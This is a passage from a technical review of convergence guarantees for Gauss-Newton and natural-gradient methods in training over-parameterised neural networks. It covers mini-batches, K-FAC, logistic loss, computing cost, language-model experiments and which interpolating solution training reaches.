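Constant damping keeps the flow from ceasing to exist, but the flow may then converge to a bad stationary point. This second failure is easier to handle in practice, because the algorithm still produces finite steps and a little noise can push it off the saddle. A positive lower bound on σ rules out both failures.

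The conservation law partly extends to real networks. In a ReLU network without biases, vⱼ² − ‖uⱼ‖² stays constant for every hidden unit j under all three flows, as long as no unit has an input of exactly zero on a data point. If a unit's input and output weights start with different sizes, they therefore cannot all shrink to zero. This is enough to keep K positive with one data point and products vⱼuⱼ, but not with many data points, because the rows of J can become linearly dependent even while every unit's weights remain large.

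### Gradient flow and the distribution of units

Gradient flow has a longer record of global convergence results under mean-field scaling. Most of them describe the network by the distribution of its units' weights (v, u). The output is linear in this distribution, so the loss is convex in it. However, this convexity applies to mixtures of two distributions, and training moves the units instead of mixing distributions. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* notes that convergence to a global minimum therefore does not follow directly from convexity.

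Chizat and Bach closed much of this gap in 2018 by starting with units that point in every direction. Suppose the flow settled at a distribution with excess loss. By convexity, adding a unit with certain weights would lower the loss. Because the units are spread out, some would be close enough to those weights to still be moving towards lower loss, so the flow could not have settled. The theorem holds at infinite width and assumes that the flow converges. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) describes existing convergence results under this scaling as mainly qualitative, without explicit rates.

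*Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) reviews another route to global convergence, mean-field Langevin dynamics. Each unit follows the gradient plus random noise, and a penalty on the squared weights keeps the units from drifting away. As the number of units goes to infinity, training finds the global optimum of an objective that includes the penalty and the effect of the noise, so the training error need not be zero.

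Chizat and Bach's argument doesn't help much with Gauss-Newton. It shows that a limit of the flow must be a global minimum, but this is automatic for Gauss-Newton because the residual decays as r = r₀e⁻ᵗ. A convergence proof still needs to show that the flow exists for all time.

*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) argues instead that a singular kernel is improbable. K is singular with probability zero at the initial weights, and the paper argues that training preserves this property. The argument suits gradient flow because the flow's velocity varies smoothly with the weights, so over any fixed time it carries sets of probability zero to sets of probability zero. But exponential decay also needs the smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero as time goes to infinity. This fails in the earlier model with output s − s², where gradient flow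 from every starting point in a disc ends at the origin. The argument fails at an earlier step for the Gauss-Newton flow, because the velocity blows up where K is singular.

The noise that Tsipory and colleagues add to gradient flow gives control of the kernel at later times, in deep networks too. They combine it with a penalty on the squared weights, chosen so that the long-run distribution of the weights is the initial Gaussian multiplied by a factor that decreases with the loss. By an inequality modelled on the second law of thermodynamics, an event that is rare at the start then remains rare at every later time. One case of the inequality is

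P(K badly conditioned at time t) ≤ C·√P(K badly conditioned at the start),

where C depends on the initial loss and the noise level, and is bounded by a constant in the settings they study. If the probability is 10⁻¹² at the start, it is at most about 10⁻⁶ times C at any later time. In the experiments, the Jacobian did move away from its initial value.

The noise sets a floor below which the guaranteed loss does not fall. Weaker noise lowers the floor but requires a wider network. If the initial outputs are of order 1, the minimum width is of order n²/g⁴ up to logarithms, where g² is now the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's G, averaged over the random start. The method extends to flows that multiply the gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix, if the noise uses the same matrix. This extension does not cover Gauss-Newton, because its matrix changes with the weights.

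### Two-stage training

The output weights can fit the data whenever G is invertible, so an algorithm can let the features change freely first and interpolate the data afterwards. *A Recipe for Global Convergence Guarantee in Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Sun, 2021) turns this idea into a procedure for any first-order training method.

1. Train all the weights in the usual way for a chosen number of steps.
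2. Add a small Gaussian perturbation to every weight except those of the last layer.
3. Continue training in a way that never lowers the rank of K, for instance by training only the last layer.

The proof requires one set of hidden weights at which the last hidden layer's outputs on the n data points, with a constant feature added for the bias, form a matrix with linearly independent rows. If the activations are analytic, the determinant argument used earlier for K then shows that the rows are independent at almost all hidden weights, so they are independent after the random perturbation with probability one. The last stage is then a convex problem. Kawaguchi and Sun prove that this condition holds for fully connected networks with softplus activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, when the last hidden layer has about n units and the other layers have about as many units as there are inputs.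 They checked the condition numerically for deep residual networks on standard image data sets.

This guarantee holds whatever happens in the first stage, even if it gets stuck. Suppose the two-weight network has stopped at the origin and the perturbation moves u to 0.01. The last stage then converges to the interpolating solution (v, u) = (200, 0.01), but gradient descent approaches it at the rate u² = 0.0001, and the output weight is very large. G is invertible with probability one, but this gives no useful lower bound on g².

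Gauss-Newton can handle the last stage, where the model is linear and one full step fits the data. It can also train all the weights once the residual is small enough for the third proposition of Arbel and colleagues to apply. In that case, the features come from the first stage, and the proposition covers only the last part of training.

Variable projection takes the idea further and keeps the output weights optimal for the current features at all times. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* uses this strategy to reduce the problem to training the distribution of the features. If G is invertible, exactly optimal output weights leave no residual to drive the features, so over-parameterised networks need a penalty. With the penalty (ε/2) times the average squared output weight, the best output weights give the objective

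(ε/2)·yᵀ(G + εI)⁻¹y,

which depends only on the features. Training the features lowers it by making G large in the direction of the targets. The residual is −ε(G + εI)⁻¹y, so the fit is exact only in the limit ε → 0.

### Gauss-Newton from an arbitrary start

As of late 2026, no published theorem for Gauss-Newton or natural gradient descent appears to cover general training data, substantial feature movement and ordinary random initialisation together. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) write that the existing theory is meaningful mainly in the kernel regime and call convergence outside it "a largely open question". The kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit that Riedl and colleagues study, and the fixed-width theory of Zheng and colleagues requires full column rank.

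One special case is within reach. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, proved that gradient flow under mean-field scaling drives the loss of a wide one-hidden-layer network to zero at a linear rate if the input dimension d is at least n. The form of the kernel suggests why. The hidden weights contribute to K the matrix with entries

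(xᵢ·xₖ) · (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ²φ′(uⱼ·xᵢ)φ′(uⱼ·xₖ).

If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, the matrix of products xᵢ·xₖ has a positive smallest eigenvalue χ. For each data point xᵢ, take the average of vⱼ²φ′(uⱼ·xᵢ)² over the units j. By a standard fact about entrywise products of such matrices, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least χ times the smallest of these averages. To keep this bound away from zero, each data point only needs enough units that respond to it. In a comparison table, Zheng and colleagues list a required width of order log n for this paper.

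The same estimate applies to Gauss-Newton, because σ depends on the weights and not on the training method. Suppose the output weights are fixed during training and the slope of the activation function is always at least s > 0, as for a smoothed leaky ReLU. Then σ² is at least s²χ times the average squared output weight, at every weight vector. The speed of the Gauss-Newton flow is at most ‖r‖/σ, so its path is never longer than ‖r₀‖/σ. The flow therefore exists for all time and reaches zero loss from any start, at any width. The argument does not require the features to stay near their initial values.

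The assumptions are severe, because a linear function of the inputs already fits the data when the inputs are linearly independent. The convergence result does not automatically hold when the output weights are trained too. The two-weight network has n = d = 1 and an activation with slope 1, but training it from (1, −1) breaks down because v reaches zero.

Chen and colleagues also extend this idea to a multi-layer model, using gradient flow instead of Gauss-Newton. They train only the second-to-last layer and prove linear convergence to zero loss for any input dimension. The inputs to that layer are the outputs of a wide layer below it, and these outputs can be linearly independent even when the original inputs are not.

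Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, trains every layer of a network of any depth. The algorithm gives each hidden layer its own target outputs for each data point, and takes gradient steps on one layer's weights or targets at a time, from the last layer back to the first. The activation function is strictly increasing with slope bounded away from zero, so it is invertible and each layer's problem has a solution when its weight matrix is well conditioned. The first layer's inputs are the fixed data, so Akiyama again assumes that they are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. Akiyama extends the result to ReLU, which is not invertible, by adding skip connections and a step that keeps the targets non-negative.

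## Finite steps, mini-batches and other losses

The theorems on wide networks mostly concern a method that computes the exact Gauss-Newton step on the whole training set for squared error. Practical training uses small batches, approximations of the curvature that need less computation, penalties on the weights and losses other than squared error. Convergence proofs exist for mini-batches in a fixed order, for one approximation of the curvature and for strongly convex losses, all in the kernel regime. For networks of practical size, there are only experimental results.

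### Mini-batches

A mini-batch Gauss-Newton step uses only the rows J_B of the Jacobian and the entries r_B of the residual that belong to a batch B of b data points:

s = −J_Bᵀ(J_B J_Bᵀ)⁻¹r_B.

The linear system shrinks from n×n to b×b. If the network were linear in its weights, the step would fit the batch exactly, but it would also change the outputs on all the other points.

Suppose a linear model is trained on two data points, one per batch, and the kernel entries are 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Fitting one point subtracts 0.9 times its residual from the residual of the other.

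| Step | Residual on point 1 | Residual on point 2 | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Fit point 1 | 0 | −1.9 | 3.61 |
| Fit point 2 | 1.71 | 0 | 2.92 |
| Fit point 1 | 0 | −1.539 | 2.37 |
| Fit point 2 | 1.385 | 0 | 1.92 |

The loss is still above its starting value after a full pass over the data. Each later pass multiplies the residual by 0.9² = 0.81, whereas a single full-batch step would reduce it to zero.

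The method converges because each step moves the weights to the nearest point in the set of weights that fit the current batch. In a linear model this set is flat and contains every interpolating solution, so the step brings the weights closer to all of them, even when the loss rises. If the batches had no common solution, as in most under-parameterised problems, full steps would keep moving the weights between the solutions of different batches.

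Cai and colleagues turn this into a proof by treating a whole pass as one matrix. They write the initial kernel as D − L − Lᵀ, where D contains the b×b diagonal blocks and −L the blocks below them. In the linear model, a pass multiplies the residual by

A = Lᵀ(D − L)⁻¹,

which is the iteration matrix of the block Gauss-Seidel method for linear systems. All eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in magnitude when the kernel is positive definite. A is not symmetric, so the residual can grow at first, as it does in the table. The proof assumes that A is diagonalisable and measures the possible growth by μ, the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors. The rest of the proof shows that, in a wide enough network, the matrix for each actual pass stays close to A.

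The theorem covers undamped full steps on batches of equal size that follow each other in a fixed cyclic order. After T passes the residual is at most

μ√n·(1 − cκ∞²/n²)ᵀ

for some constant c, where the exponent is T and κ∞ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. The required width is of order μ²n¹⁸/κ∞¹⁶. With 1,000 data points and κ∞ = 0.1, this is 10⁷⁰ even if μ is 1, compared with 10¹⁶ for the full-batch theorem. If c is 1, the guaranteed reduction takes about 700 million passes to shrink the residual a thousandfold. Full-batch gradient descent has a better guarantee than that, so the theorem establishes convergence but no gain in speed. The rate is certainly pessimistic, because it does not depend on the batch size, although a single batch of n points makes A zero.

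The required width grows like μ², and μ can become very large when A is close to a non-diagonalisable matrix. The assumption that A is diagonalisable is therefore not as harmless as Cai and colleagues say, even though a tiny perturbation makes any matrix diagonalisable.

Their experiments go well beyond the theorem. They trained a 32-layer residual network to predict age from 60,000 photographs of faces, with batches of 128 and some damping. The training loss fell almost to zero within 30 passes through the data. Stochastic gradient descent reduced the loss much more slowly, both per pass and in computing time.

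A mini-batch step has to use the curvature of its own batch. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, analyse the alternative of multiplying the gradient from one data point by the inverse curvature of the whole data distribution. For linear regression with d Gaussian inputs and exact targets, a step of size η multiplies the expected loss by

1 − 2η + η²(d + 2).

With 100 inputs, a full step multiplies the loss by 101. The best step size is 1/102, which lowers the loss by about 1 per cent per step.

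### Approximate curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is a widely used approximation to natural gradient descent. A layer's curvature matrix is an average over the data of Kronecker products of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the derivatives with respect to its units. K-FAC replaces this average of products with the product of the two averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, it stores two matrices with a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

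Zhang and colleagues proved that K-FAC also drives the loss of a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer to zero. Let X be the n×d matrix of inputs, and let

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

A K-FAC step of size η multiplies the residual on data point i by approximately 1 − ηhᵢ, where hᵢ is the point's leverage, whereas an exact step multiplies every residual by 1 − η. The leverages add up to d, so their average is d/n, and the step size must be larger than 1 to compensate. The highest leverage roughly limits how large the step size can be, so points with low leverage converge slowly.

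In the theorem, η is of the order of the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, and each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − η/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If η equals the smallest eigenvalue and the condition number of XᵀX is 10, the guaranteed reduction is 10 per cent per step. For gradient descent, the corresponding guarantee depends on the condition number of K, which is usually much larger. The required width is somewhat larger than for exact steps. The printed width requirement falls as the condition number of XᵀX rises, which is probably a misprint, since the weights move further when convergence is slow.

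Ryo Karakida and Kazuki Osawa showed in 2020 that several approximations keep the fast rate of exact natural gradient descent in the infinite-width limit, even for deep networks. The simplest one ignores all interactions between layers. In a network with q layers, where J_l contains the columns of J that belong to layer l, the step for layer l is −J_lᵀ(J_l J_lᵀ)⁻¹r if every J_l has full row rank. Each layer's step cancels the whole linearised residual, so the q steps together overshoot and change the residual by −qr. With three layers, a full step turns r into −2r and training diverges, but a step size of 1/3 reproduces the exact Gauss-Newton step on the outputs. Karakida and Osawa use the term isotropy for this property, meaning that the approximate method moves the outputs straight towards the targets, as the exact one does.

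K-FAC has the same property in a layer between two wide hidden layers. The layer's inputs are n activation vectors, which can be linearly independent, in which case every leverage is 1. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are the raw data, and the leverages are below 1 when there are more data points than input dimensions.

Cruder approximations can lose the whole advantage over gradient descent. Liu and colleagues construct a linear regression problem with d perfectly correlated inputs and d independent ones, all of variance 1. The exact method solves it in one step. The diagonal entries of the curvature matrix are all equal, so a method that keeps only the diagonal is the same as gradient descent. The correlated inputs limit its step size to 2/d, which is far too small for the independent ones.

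### Regularised objectives

With a penalty on the weights, the goal is no longer zero training error. For the objective ½‖r‖² + (τ/2)‖w‖², the Gauss-Newton step is

s = −(JᵀJ + τI)⁻¹(Jᵀr + τw).

This is the iteratively regularised Gauss-Newton method from inverse problems, with constant regularisation towards the origin. In a linear model, the minimiser leaves a fraction τ/(κ + τ) of each component of the targets unfitted, where κ is the corresponding eigenvalue of K. With τ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.001, that fraction is about 9 per cent.

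Adeoye, Petersen and Bemporad (2024), in *Regularized Gauss-Newton for Optimizing Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and a more general penalty g. They require g to be convex and generalised self-concordant, meaning its third derivative is bounded in terms of its second. This prevents the penalty's curvature from changing abruptly during a step and gives a step-size formula that needs little tuning. The second derivative of g replaces the damping term. Examples of g include smooth versions of the sum of absolute weights, a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

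Under these assumptions, the network's outputs come within squared distance ε of those of a reference model after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The reference model may itself be a regularised fit, so the theorem does not imply zero training error. The theorem also assumes that two inequalities for the matrix that governs the outputs hold at every step up to the final one. Adeoye and colleagues expect over-parameterisation and a small enough penalty to ensure these inequalities, but do not derive them from the width or the initial weights. The result is therefore conditional, like the theorems that assume J keeps full row rank.

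Their main experiment, run on a laptop, used 1,000 data points with 20 inputs and a network of 500 hidden units. The regularised method performed better than gradient descent and took no longer in total. In a second experiment, they varied the penalty strength from 10⁻⁸ to 1. Stronger penalties gave a larger training error and more zero weights.

### The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

For a loss ℓ other than squared error, the natural replacement for JᵀJ is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

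JᵀHJ,

where H contains the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the network's outputs. The method linearises the network but keeps the curvature of the loss. If ℓ is convex in the outputs, JᵀHJ has no negative eigenvalues. For squared error H is the identity, and for the usual classification losses JᵀHJ is also the Fisher matrix of natural gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues extended their convergence theorem to losses that are ν-strongly convex in the outputs and have a gradient with Lipschitz constant Λ. They kept the ordinary matrix JᵀJ. In a very wide network, the method then behaves like gradient descent applied directly to the outputs, and with the best step size the squared distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of

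((Λ − ν)/(Λ + ν))²

per step. This is 0.67 when Λ/ν = 10 and 0.96 when Λ/ν = 100. They expect the dependence on Λ/ν to disappear with JᵀHJ, but do not prove it.

### Why logistic loss is different

For a data point with label 1, the logistic loss of an output f is log(1 + e^(−f)). Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is the predicted probability of the label. This is 0.000045 at f = 10 and goes to zero as f grows, so the loss is not ν-strongly convex for any ν > 0.

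The loss also has no finite minimiser on separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without error, and it approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity. Every data set is separable for an over-parameterised network that can produce any outputs on the training data. The weights then have no interpolating solution to converge to, and their path has infinite length. The basic convergence argument needs a finite path to keep σ away from zero.

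If the outputs could move freely, each full step with JᵀHJ would raise f by (1 − q)/(q(1 − q)) = 1/q. From f = 0 the outputs go to 2, 3.14 and 4.18, and later steps add about 1 each. The loss therefore shrinks by a factor of about e = 2.72 per step, fast but not quadratic, while the weights keep moving at an almost constant speed. An argument that controls J only near the initial weights can still show that training reaches a chosen loss, but the region in which J must stay well-behaved grows as that loss shrinks. An average loss of 0.001, for example, requires outputs of about 6.9.

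Constant damping removes the fast rate. H goes to zero as the predictions become confident, so λ eventually outweighs JᵀHJ and the method turns into slow gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest making such losses strongly convex by adding a squared penalty. Their theorem requires this penalty to act on the outputs, so the theorem would not apply with a penalty on the weights.

### A step-size threshold

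Noisy labels give the logistic loss a finite minimiser, but Gauss-Newton can still diverge. Liu and colleagues compare Gauss-Newton with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Their model has d possible inputs and d weights θᵢ, which all start at 1/√d. On input i the output is θᵢ², and the label is 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The model is d copies of the two-weight network f(v, u) = vu with v and u tied together, trained with logistic loss.

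With d = 10,000 and a label probability of 0.75, the weights start at 0.01 and the minimiser is 1.048. The derivative of θ² is tiny at the start, so an undamped Gauss-Newton step of size η moves each weight by about 50η. With η = 0.05, the weights go to 2.5 and then settle at the minimiser. With η = 0.06, they go to 3.01, where the predicted probability is already 0.9999. The curvature there is almost zero, so the next step takes them to −18, and the step after that is too large for a computer to represent. The two-weight network with squared error also overshot from (0.1, 0.1), but its curvature grew with the weights and brought them back.

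In general, the weight diverges if every step size satisfies

η ≥ c·√(log(1/θ₀))·(θ₀ + λ/θ₀),

where θ₀ is its starting value, λ the damping and c a constant. If the step size never increases during training, it must therefore end below this threshold, which is of order √(log d/d) without damping. Near the minimiser, each undamped step multiplies the error by 1 − η. With η = 0.05, a thousandfold reduction takes 135 steps, although a full step would converge superlinearly there.

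Damping raises the threshold, but it also slows the weights that belong to rare inputs, because their curvature is small. Let M be the ratio between the frequencies of the most and least common inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that, whatever the damping, each step near the solution multiplies the error by at least

1 − c·√(log d)·max(1/√d, √d/M),

where c is again a constant. If M is of order d, Gauss-Newton needs at least on the order of √d steps per fixed reduction in error, up to logarithms. A simplified form of Adam, which reduces to moving each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, needs a number of steps that does not depend on d.

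This lower bound assumes a constant λ and step sizes that never increase, as in common training schedules. It does not cover line search, which chooses a new step size at each iteration, or the usual Levenberg-Marquardt rules, which would reject the step to 3.01 if it raised the loss and would lower the damping near the solution. Liu and colleagues also found in experiments that, with large batches, Adam converged faster than Gauss-Newton on a 2,048-dimensional version of the problem and on a one-layer transformer, for which they approximated the curvature layer by layer.

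### What a step costs

The n×n form of the step needs the matrix K, which has n² entries. With 60,000 data points, K takes 14.4 gigabytes in single precision. For a network with a million weights, the Jacobian J has 60 billion entries and takes 240 gigabytes, unless the program computes it in pieces. Forming K by multiplying J by Jᵀ takes about 2n²p = 7.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, 100 times as many as solving the system, which takes about n³/3 = 7.2 × 10¹³. At the peak speed of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, forming K would take about six minutes and solving the system about four seconds. With ten outputs per data point, K would have 100 times as many entries.

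Wang and colleagues avoid storing J by computing a few rows at a time, and they avoid multiple outputs by defining one residual per data point, the square root of its loss. For classification, the resulting JᵀJ is not the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. They measured the following on A100 processors with images of handwritten digits:

| Network | Weights | Batch | Linear system | Processors | Time per step | Memory per processor |
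|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61,706 | 8,192 | p×p | 1 | 12.65 s | 45.8 GB |
| LeNet-5 | 61,706 | 8,192 | n×n | 1 | 1.5 s | 1.37 GB |
| Convolutional | 1,000,022,632 | 256 | n×n | 1 | 317.2 s | 60.0 GB |
| Convolutional | 1,000,022,632 | 256 | n×n | 8 | 39.8 s | 60.0 GB |

At 39.8 seconds per step, one pass over the 60,000 images would take 2.6 hours. The linear solve takes less than 0.03 per cent of the time on the largest network. Most of the time goes into computing rows of J, which the program repeats 64 times per step to save memory.

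The same experiments found that the n×n form is also more accurate numerically. In single precision with λ = 0.001, the error in the computed step was 21 to 280 per cent in the p×p form and at most 1.3 per cent in the n×n form. Wang and colleagues tested the speed and accuracy of individual steps, but not whether training converges.

Subspace methods reduce computation in another way, by restricting each step to a small set of directions. *Adaptive Hybrid Subspace Levenberg Marquardt Algorithm with Adequacy Monitor* combines the gradient, recent steps and directions of high curvature, then adds directions until the subspace contains a fixed share of the squared gradient. Hoang compared this method with others on a laptop, across 100 random starts. The tasks were to fit the damped oscillation with its 40,000 noisy points and to learn the parity of 13 bits from about 7,400 examples with 621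 weights.

| Method | Curve fitting: average time | Starts that reached the noise level | Parity: average time | Starts that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenberg-Marquardt | 83.0 s | 100 | 5.8 s | 92 |
| Krylov subspace | 132.8 s | 100 | 6.3 s | 89 |
| Hybrid subspace | 25.9 s | 100 | 3.7 s | 100 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 30.9 s | 41 | 13.2 s | 92 |
| Adam | 24.3 s | 0 | 5.7 s | 100 |

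Both networks have fewer weights than data points, so the theorems on over-parameterised networks do not apply. Even in an over-parameterised network, a step restricted to a subspace with fewer than n directions generally cannot cancel the linearised residual, so the theorems for full Gauss-Newton steps do not apply either, and only the guarantee of a stationary point remains.

### Language models

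Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the full Gauss-Newton method in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, training language models with 45 million and 150 million weights on web text. To avoid forming the curvature matrix, at each step they linearise the network, expand the loss to second order, and approximately minimise the result by running Muon, an existing optimiser, for many small steps. A line search then sets the length of the Gauss-Newton step.

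With very large batches, Gauss-Newton reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP, a strong recent optimiser that uses approximate curvature, needed 292. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignores interactions between layers, an approximation that Karakida and Osawa had justified for infinitely wide networks, needed 78 steps, so it kept most of the gain. These figures count steps, not time, and each Gauss-Newton step takes much more computation. Abreu and colleagues use the method to find out how much optimisers could gain from better curvature information, and don't present it as a practical optimiser.

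No convergence theorem covers these runs, which use cross-entropy, the multi-class version of logistic loss, and solve each linearised problem only approximately. Language models also usually train on many more words than they have weights. All runs started from a model already trained briefly with AdamW, and Abreu and colleagues found the line search essential for stable training.

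## Which interpolating solution is reached

The interpolating solutions of an over-parameterised network usually form a surface of dimension p − n. They all agree on the training data but give different outputs on new inputs, so the test error depends on which solution training reaches. The convergence theorems for Gauss-Newton do not cover which one that is. If the Jacobian J stays constant, Gauss-Newton and gradient descent reach the same solution, so any difference between their solutions must come from changes in J.

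### One solution for linear models

Suppose the model is linear in its weights, so that J is constant. The steps of gradient descent, Gauss-Newton and Levenberg-Marquardt all have the form Jᵀa, which means that they lie in the row space of J, the set of all combinations of its rows. Sums of such steps also lie there, so from w₀ each method can reach only points of the form w₀ + Jᵀa. If J has full row rank, exactly one of these points fits the targets y:

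w* = w₀ + Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(y − Jw₀).

w* is the interpolating solution nearest the start, for the same reason that the Gauss-Newton step is the shortest one that cancels the linearised residual. All three methods converge to w*. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) note in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* that the same holds for momentum and mini-batch gradient descent. Damping changes the path but not the end point, provided the steps continue until the residual vanishes.

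Methods that multiply the gradient by some other matrix can leave the row space. Consider a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained from zero weights on one data point, x = (2, 1) with target 5. Suppose new inputs have independent entries with mean zero and variances 4 and 1.

| Method | Solution | Mean squared output on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, Gauss-Newton, Levenberg-Marquardt | (2, 1) | 17 |
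| Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 13.9 |
| Natural gradient with the covariance of new inputs | (1.25, 2.5) | 12.5 |

The last method uses the Fisher matrix of the whole data distribution (the population Fisher) instead of the one computed from the training data. Amari and colleagues show that it finds the interpolating function with the smallest mean square over the distribution. If the true weights are (2, 1), gradient descent finds them exactly, while this method has a test error of 4.5. If they are (0.5, 4), gradient descent has a test error of 18 and this method's is still 4.5.

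Amari and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with many inputs, the population version has the lowest test error due to noise in the targets among a general class of such methods. This part of the error equals the noise variance when there are twice as many weights as data points. Gradient descent does better when the targets are clean and the true weights have no preferred direction. In a linear model, Gauss-Newton has neither the advantage nor the disadvantage relative to gradient descent, because it computes its matrix from the training data, although these results are sometimes read as a comparison of the two.

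### Stopping early

If training stops before the residual reaches zero, the final weights depend on the path taken. In a linear model the Gauss-Newton flow moves the weights in a straight line from w₀ to w*, because every component of the residual shrinks at the same rate. Gradient flow fits the components with large eigenvalues first.

The earlier inverse problem with three unknowns shows how this can do harm. An error of 0.02 in one measurement puts the exact fit at distance 2 from the true solution, and all the methods end at that fit. On the way, gradient flow comes within 1.03 of the true solution and Levenberg-Marquardt with λ = 0.01 comes within 1.04, but the Gauss-Newton flow never gets closer than 1.63, because it fits the noise at the same rate as the reliable measurements. With accurate data the order reverses, because the Gauss-Newton flow's straight path then leads to the true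 solution, while gradient flow takes thousands of times longer to recover the last unknown.

### When the Jacobian changes

In a nonlinear model, the row space of J changes as the weights change, so two methods that always step within the current row space can end at different solutions. This can happen in a model with three weights, a, b and c, that all start at zero. The model outputs 10a on the first data point, which has target 10, and b + ac on the second, which has target 1. On a new input, it outputs c.

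| Method | Final (a, b, c) | Output on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| One full Gauss-Newton step | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Gauss-Newton flow | (1, 0.71, 0.29) | 0.29 |
| Gradient flow | (1, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |

At the start a is zero, so a small change in c affects neither training output, and the full Gauss-Newton step does not change c. This single step fits both points, so training ends before J has changed. Under gradient flow, a grows gradually, and c begins to affect the second output. Gradient flow fits the first point about a hundred times faster than the second, so a is almost 1 by the time the second residual starts to fall, and b and c then contribute equally to fitting the second point.

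In this example, gradient flow ends very close to the interpolating solution nearest the starting point. This does not hold in general. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that outside the kernel regime, the limit of gradient flow differs from the interpolating solution of smallest norm. Very wide networks with 1/√m scaling are nearly linear in their weights, so for them gradient descent and Gauss-Newton should again give almost the same network.

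### Shallow networks with a known target

Arbel and colleagues tested directly which solution training reaches. They drew 500 training inputs from a 10-dimensional Gaussian and computed the targets with a "teacher", a random ReLU network with 5 hidden units. The "student" had 5,000 hidden units, 55,000 weights and mean-field scaling. Its output weights started at zero, and its hidden weights were initialised from a Gaussian with a standard deviation between 10⁻³ and 10³. All 720 runs used the full batch, so neither sampling noise nor an approximate curvature matrix could affect the outcome. Step sizes ranged from 10⁻³ to 10³, and the Gauss-Newton runs used damping equal to the smallest eigenvalue of K.

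They compared both methods with a random-features model, which keeps the hidden weights at their initial values and solves for the output weights. They also measured how well the student's hidden weights lined up with the teacher's, and recomputed the test error after refitting the output weights exactly on the trained hidden features.

With large initial weights, Gauss-Newton and gradient descent had the same test error as random features, as expected in the kernel regime. With small initial weights, both had lower test error. The conservation law for ReLU networks explains why the scale matters. Since vⱼ starts at zero, ‖uⱼ‖² always equals its initial value plus vⱼ². If uⱼ starts large, a small vⱼ is enough to fit the data and uⱼ hardly changes. If uⱼ starts at a scale of 10⁻³, nearly all of its final size has to come from training.

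Larger step sizes improved the features that gradient descent learned, up to the point where it diverged, but worsened those that Gauss-Newton learned. The best step sizes were 100 for gradient descent and 0.01 for Gauss-Newton. The three-weight model behaves the same way, since its full Gauss-Newton step uses only the initial Jacobian.

With small steps, Gauss-Newton also showed what Arbel and colleagues call hidden learning. For much of training, the training and test losses barely changed, while the test loss after refitting the output weights fell steadily. The trained output weights fitted the learned features well only near the end. Under gradient descent, the test losses with and without refitting stayed close together.

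If a network's outputs start at zero, the undamped Gauss-Newton flow gives training outputs of exactly (1 − e⁻ᵗ)y at time t, so they stay proportional to the targets y throughout training. The weights can grow a lot while the loss has barely fallen. For example, when the two-weight network f(v, u) = vu is trained on the target 2 from v = u = 0.001, the flow has lowered the loss by only 2 per cent at t = 0.01, but the weights have already grown 140-fold, to a tenth of their final size.

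By the formulas in the paper, a step size of 0.01 on 500 points removes at most 0.002 per cent of the residual per step, so even 100,000 steps, the limit for Gauss-Newton, would leave at least 13 per cent. The network with the best Gauss-Newton features therefore probably did not interpolate the training data until the refit. Arbel and colleagues emphasise this trade-off between learning good features and reducing the training loss quickly.

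The pattern held over five random seeds and on a version of the MNIST digit images with targets from a trained teacher. Which method had the lower test error overall depended on the activation. Gauss-Newton did better with a smooth activation close to ReLU, and gradient descent did better with a smoother one. The main experiment used a student with a single hidden layer and noise-free synthetic targets that a tiny network can represent. When comparing initial scales, Arbel and colleagues picked the step sizes by test loss, so those results show what each method can achieve with ideal tuning, not what a user without test data would get.

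### Spectral bias and delayed generalisation

Gradient descent is slow to learn the rapidly oscillating parts of a target, a tendency usually called spectral bias. Gauss-Newton removes this bias in the kernel regime. Jiang and colleagues checked this in January 2026 by fitting a sum of three sine waves at 100 points with a small tanh network. The first ten frequencies of the error decayed at the same exponential rate under Gauss-Newton. This advantage ended when the network left the kernel regime.

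They then studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. Two earlier papers had attributed the delay to a long stay in the kernel regime, where spectral bias slows progress. If so, a method that gets through this regime quickly should shorten the delay. Levenberg-Marquardt did shorten it on modular addition with a shallow network, on polynomial regression and on MNIST.

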